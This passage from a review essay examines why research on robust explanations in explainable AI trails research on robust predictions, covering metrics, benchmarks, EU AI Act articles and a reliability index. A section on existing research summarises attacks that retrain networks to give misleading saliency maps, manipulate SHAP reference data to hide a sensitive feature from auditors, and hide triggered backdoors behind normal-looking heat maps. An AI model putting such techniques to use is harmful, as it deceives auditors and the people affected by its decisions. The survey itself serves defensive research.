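Research on explanations is also at an earlier stage. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, observe that earlier attacks on surrogate explanations showed that weaknesses exist but not how large they are. They propose finding the smallest number of changes to a text that lowers the similarity between the old and new explanations to a fixed level. In 2016, researchers studying predictions were already using an attack called DeepFool to look for the smallest change that flips a label.

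### Does explanation research have to wait?

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems, that a satisfying solution for robust explanations "does not yet exist". The main difficulty, they argue, is that an explanation can be robust only if the model is robust too. If they are right, research on explanations has to follow research on predictions.

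Working on predictions first makes some sense, since a faithful explanation of an erratic model will be erratic. But Levine and colleagues found that adversarial training, which makes predictions more robust, hardly made saliency maps more stable. Boopathy and colleagues (2020) trained networks only to keep their explanations robust, without the usual adversarial training of the predictions, and report that the predictions became robust as well. Researchers could therefore have worked on explanations first.

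The other proposed causes are real difficulties, and researchers have documented most of them. But the claim that they held back research on explanations is conjecture, because testing it would require a study of how researchers choose their topics.

### Predictions have labels

Testers can mark a prediction against its label, but for explanations, Longo and colleagues say, there is no gold standard.

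An attacker can use the original explanation for comparison, so the attack doesn't require a known correct explanation. The lack of one matters later, when somebody has to decide whether the new explanation is wrong or accurately describes a changed computation.

Some data sets do come with answers for checking explanations. In CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, the designers know which objects each question concerns. But like the box tests on ImageNet, these answers only show what the network should look at, which may not be what it uses.

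Labels also limit the harm when researchers choose a poor definition. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define robustness as consistency between a model's errors in training and in testing. They accept that a model that does very badly on both is robust under this definition. The lender's tool that prints "income" for everybody is a similar case. Anyone can identify the bad model by checking its predictions against the labels, but identifying the bad tool requires a separate test of faithfulness, and researchers disagree about how to run one.

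### One score or many?

Shared benchmarks let researchers test whether a new method makes predictions more robust than the previous best method does. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow, to the same photographs at five strengths. WILDS collects data with natural shifts, including photographs from wildlife cameras in places absent from the training data. RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks, with a fixed limit on how much an attack can change each image.

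A ranking like this is harder to set up for explanations, because the measures disagree. Repetto and colleagues, for example, used three measures to compare the saliency maps of skin photographs before and after an attack. Their figures for eight explanation methods give these rank correlations:

| Measures compared | Correlation between their rankings of the methods |
|---|---|
| SSIM and ρ | −0.12 |
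| SSIM and ℓ2 distance | −0.01 |
| ρ and ℓ2 distance | 0.72 |

A method's SSIM rank is almost useless for predicting its rank on either of the other two measures. The exact correlations come from only eight methods and one network and could easily differ elsewhere, but a leaderboard based on SSIM would clearly have ordered the methods differently from one based on ρ.

Even a single measure can give different results depending on its settings. For instance, anyone running a deletion test must choose what replaces the deleted pixels and how many to remove at a time. Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) point out that without correct explanations to compare against, nobody can determine the best settings, so researchers tend to copy those of similar studies. They showed that seemingly harmless changes to the settings can greatly alter the results, across several data sets, models and explanation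 methods. A researcher could therefore pick settings that favour a new method without breaking any accepted rule. To address this, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods over many settings.

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "stability" either. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine text, images and other data, reports that people often use the word interchangeably with "robustness" to describe explanations that withstand small changes to the input. But it also describes a rumour-detection study in which Janssens and colleagues compared the top features of models trained on different parts of the data. In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025), stability is the share of features that recur when the same tool runs three times.

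A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. The plain gradient gives the same map on repeated runs with the same input, but a tiny change to that input can change the map sharply. In the network-security comparison, integrated gradients scored 0.55 for stability on one traffic dataset, although the method doesn't normally involve random sampling. The score covered many traffic records at once, so it probably reflects which records each run included.

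### When a useful explanation has to jump

Failure is also harder to define for explanations, because an explanation should sometimes change even when the prediction doesn't. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no single feature attribution method can always help people get a different decision and also always be robust.

The conflict can arise even with one feature. Suppose a lender approves requests for up to £10,000 and for £20,000 or more, but rejects everything in between. Applicants can change their request by at most £6,000. Someone who asked for £12,000 needs to ask for less, so a helpful explanation gives the amount a negative score. Someone who asked for £18,000 needs to ask for more, so the score should be positive.

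If the explanation is robust, its score can't jump between two almost identical requests, so to get from negative to positive it has to pass through zero somewhere between £12,000 and £18,000. The applicant at that point gets no advice, although she could have got a loan by changing her request. If the score jumps instead, everyone gets useful advice, but two applicants whose requests differ by a pound can get opposite advice.

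The theorem applies to methods that must work for every model, and a particular lender's model may not cause the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest avoiding the conflict by letting the explanation include several options. The applicant who asked for £15,000 could then learn that she can ask for either more or less. But most tools and tests in this field are designed for one list of scores per prediction, and a tester who penalises every jump will sometimes penalise good advice.

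### How much testing does an explanation need?

Explanations can take far more model runs to test than predictions. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tests LIME, SHAP, the counterfactual method DiCE and a random baseline on four data sets. For each data set, it runs every explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases, which makes 2,500 explanations for one explainer and one model. If each explanation needs 1,000 altered copies of the input, that is 2.5 million model runs, compared with 50 to check the model's predictions for the same cases.

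Results on the stability of an explanation method may not carry over to another model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that testers have to evaluate each combination of network and explanation method separately. In its medical-imaging experiments, ResNets had unstable explanations with both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM, while another network had much more stable ones. Even for that network, the overlap between LayerCAM maps ranged from 0.730 to 0.949, depending on the diagnosis. Ten networks and ten methods would therefore need 100 tests, compared with ten for the networks' predictions.

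Testing the robustness of explanations takes a lot of work, as is well documented, but that is probably not the main reason this research is behind. Attacks on predictions also involve many combinations of model, data, budget and attacker's knowledge. Researchers made testing predictions manageable by agreeing on a few standard cases, and they could do the same for explanations if they agreed on what to measure.

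### Who notices a wrong explanation?

A wrong diagnosis may come to light when the patient gets worse, but a wrong explanation for a correct diagnosis may go unnoticed.

There is some evidence that people miss such mistakes. In a study with domain experts, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed that misleading explanations can make people trust a problematic model. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) considered a company that lies about the reasons for its model's decisions to a customer who can only query the model over a network. The customer could ask for several explanations and look for contradictions, but Le Merrer and Trédan found that her chance of catching the lie this way is low in practice.

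Researchers don't often check explanations with users either. Of the 18,254 papers in the literature review, only 128 (0.7%) included any human evaluation. That figure is probably too low, because the reviewers only checked the 253 papers that mentioned certain terms, such as "user experiments". Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 300 major-conference papers that introduced a new explanation method. One in five evaluated the method with users, but one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few good-looking examples.

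Researchers and their funders plausibly put more effort into failures they can see, but this is the most speculative of the proposed causes. Wrong predictions can also stay hidden. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

### What does the law ask for?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

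Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires explanations to stay stable when the input changes, or sets a test of whether they are faithful.

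A lawyer could argue that the Act implies a duty to test explanations. A false explanation is arguably not meaningful, and Article 15 covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs, where a heat map might count as an output. But developers have a much clearer duty to test predictions.

The Act can't have caused a gap that already existed in 2022, when Tocchetti and colleagues did their search. It may prolong the gap by giving companies a stronger reason to pay for work on predictions. As Longo and colleagues recount, the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI separated the two topics in the same way, listing "technical robustness and safety" and "transparency and explainability" as different requirements. They also note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American banks to give reasons when they refuse credit. That law dates from the 1970s, so a legal demand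 for explanations evidently doesn't guarantee much research on their robustness.

### The research that does exist

The literature on attacks against explanations is small only compared with the literature on attacks against predictions. Baniecki and Biecek surveyed more than 50 papers and described the ten most common types of attack. They left out many papers that evaluate explanations without an attacker, so the total number of papers on the robustness of explanations is larger, though some of the papers they surveyed are about attacks on fairness measures.

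Many of these attacks do not change the input. Heo and colleagues (2019) retrained image networks so that their saliency maps became misleading while their accuracy stayed nearly the same. Laberge and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and manipulated the reference data that SHAP compares each case with. A company can choose those records to make a sensitive feature, such as sex, look less important than it is. An auditor who tests only the model will find nothing wrong.

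Noppel and colleagues (2023) hid backdoors in networks. A backdoor is a behaviour that the attacker trains into a model and later switches on with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. They built three versions, which correspond to three of the four outcomes of a stress test:

| Version | Prediction when the trigger is present | Explanation when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
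| Fooling | Kept | Changed |
| Red herring | Changed | Changed, to point somewhere else |
| Full disguise | Changed | Kept |

In a full disguise attack, the attacker controls the prediction, but the analyst sees a normal heat map beside it. In a red herring attack, the heat map draws the analyst's attention away from the trigger.

There are other defences besides those in the previous section. For example, Rieger and Hansen (2020) average the maps from several explanation methods. If an attacker fully controls one of four maps, the average can move only a quarter as far as that map does. Rieger and Hansen report that the defence holds even against an attacker who knows the network's weights and the methods used. This may be because one altered image rarely fools several methods at once. Baniecki and Biecek say it is still an open question whether developers should focus on fixing the explanation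 methods or the models.

Software for testing explanations is available too. Quantus offers over 30 measures in six categories, according to Longo and colleagues, and OpenXAI, another toolkit, has public leaderboards. With these tools, two laboratories can compute the same measure in the same way, but they still have to decide which measure matters.

### A reliability index for explanations

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, have tried to supply a common measure, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). It starts from the drift of an explanation, which is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small, ordinary changes:

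drift(x) = average over τ of d(E(x), E(τ(x)))

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + drift(x)).

Here E(x) is the list of attribution scores for the input x, τ is a randomly chosen change, and d is a measure of distance. An ERI of 1 means the explanation never changed, and values near 0 mean it changed a lot.

In the loan example from the first section, a trivial edit moved the attribution scores by 0.27. If that is the average for such edits, the ERI is 1/1.27 = 0.79. But if the tool reports its scores as percentages, the same edit moves them by 27, and the ERI drops to 0.04. Two laboratories can therefore compare their ERI values only if they use the same units or a distance measure that ignores scale.

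The index has separate versions for noise in the input, duplicated features, updates to the model, shifts in the data and the passage of time. Another formula can combine them into the single number that a leaderboard requires.

Because drift is an average, a high ERI can hide a rare but severe failure. If 99 out of 100 edits leave the explanation unchanged and one moves it by 1.41, as at the corner of max(x1, x2), the drift is 0.014 and the ERI is 0.99. An attacker would look for that one edit. Sengupta and colleagues say they measure typical behaviour rather than the worst case. SAFARI, an earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2023), searches for the worst case and separately estimates how often misleading explanations occur.

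Some versions of the index can also penalise a faithful explanation. The version for duplicated features assumes, sensibly, that giving a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't change how important temperature is. Suppose an explanation gives Celsius temperature a score of 0.6 and humidity 0.4, and the data then gain a Fahrenheit column. The test deletes the Fahrenheit score from the new explanation and compares the rest with the old one. If the new model uses only the Celsius column, a faithful explanation stays the same and the ERI is 1. If it uses only the Fahrenheit column, an equally faithful explanation gives Celsius 0, so the drift is 0.6 and the ERI is 0.63.

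The version for model updates has a similar problem. It is based on the assumption that an explanation should stay the same as long as the predictions hardly change. But the scores from loan models A and B matched for every real applicant, even though A used only income and B used only tax. If a lender replaced one model with the other, a faithful explanation would have to change completely, so its ERI would be low.

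The tool that prints "income" for every applicant scores a perfect 1 under noise, model updates and shifts in the data. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that their index doesn't replace tests of faithfulness, and their results show why. Mutual information and HSIC, two statistics that measure how strongly each feature is associated with the output across a whole data set, scored consistently higher than gradient-based methods and Shapley values. Sengupta and colleagues included them only for reference, because these statistics don't explain individual predictions.
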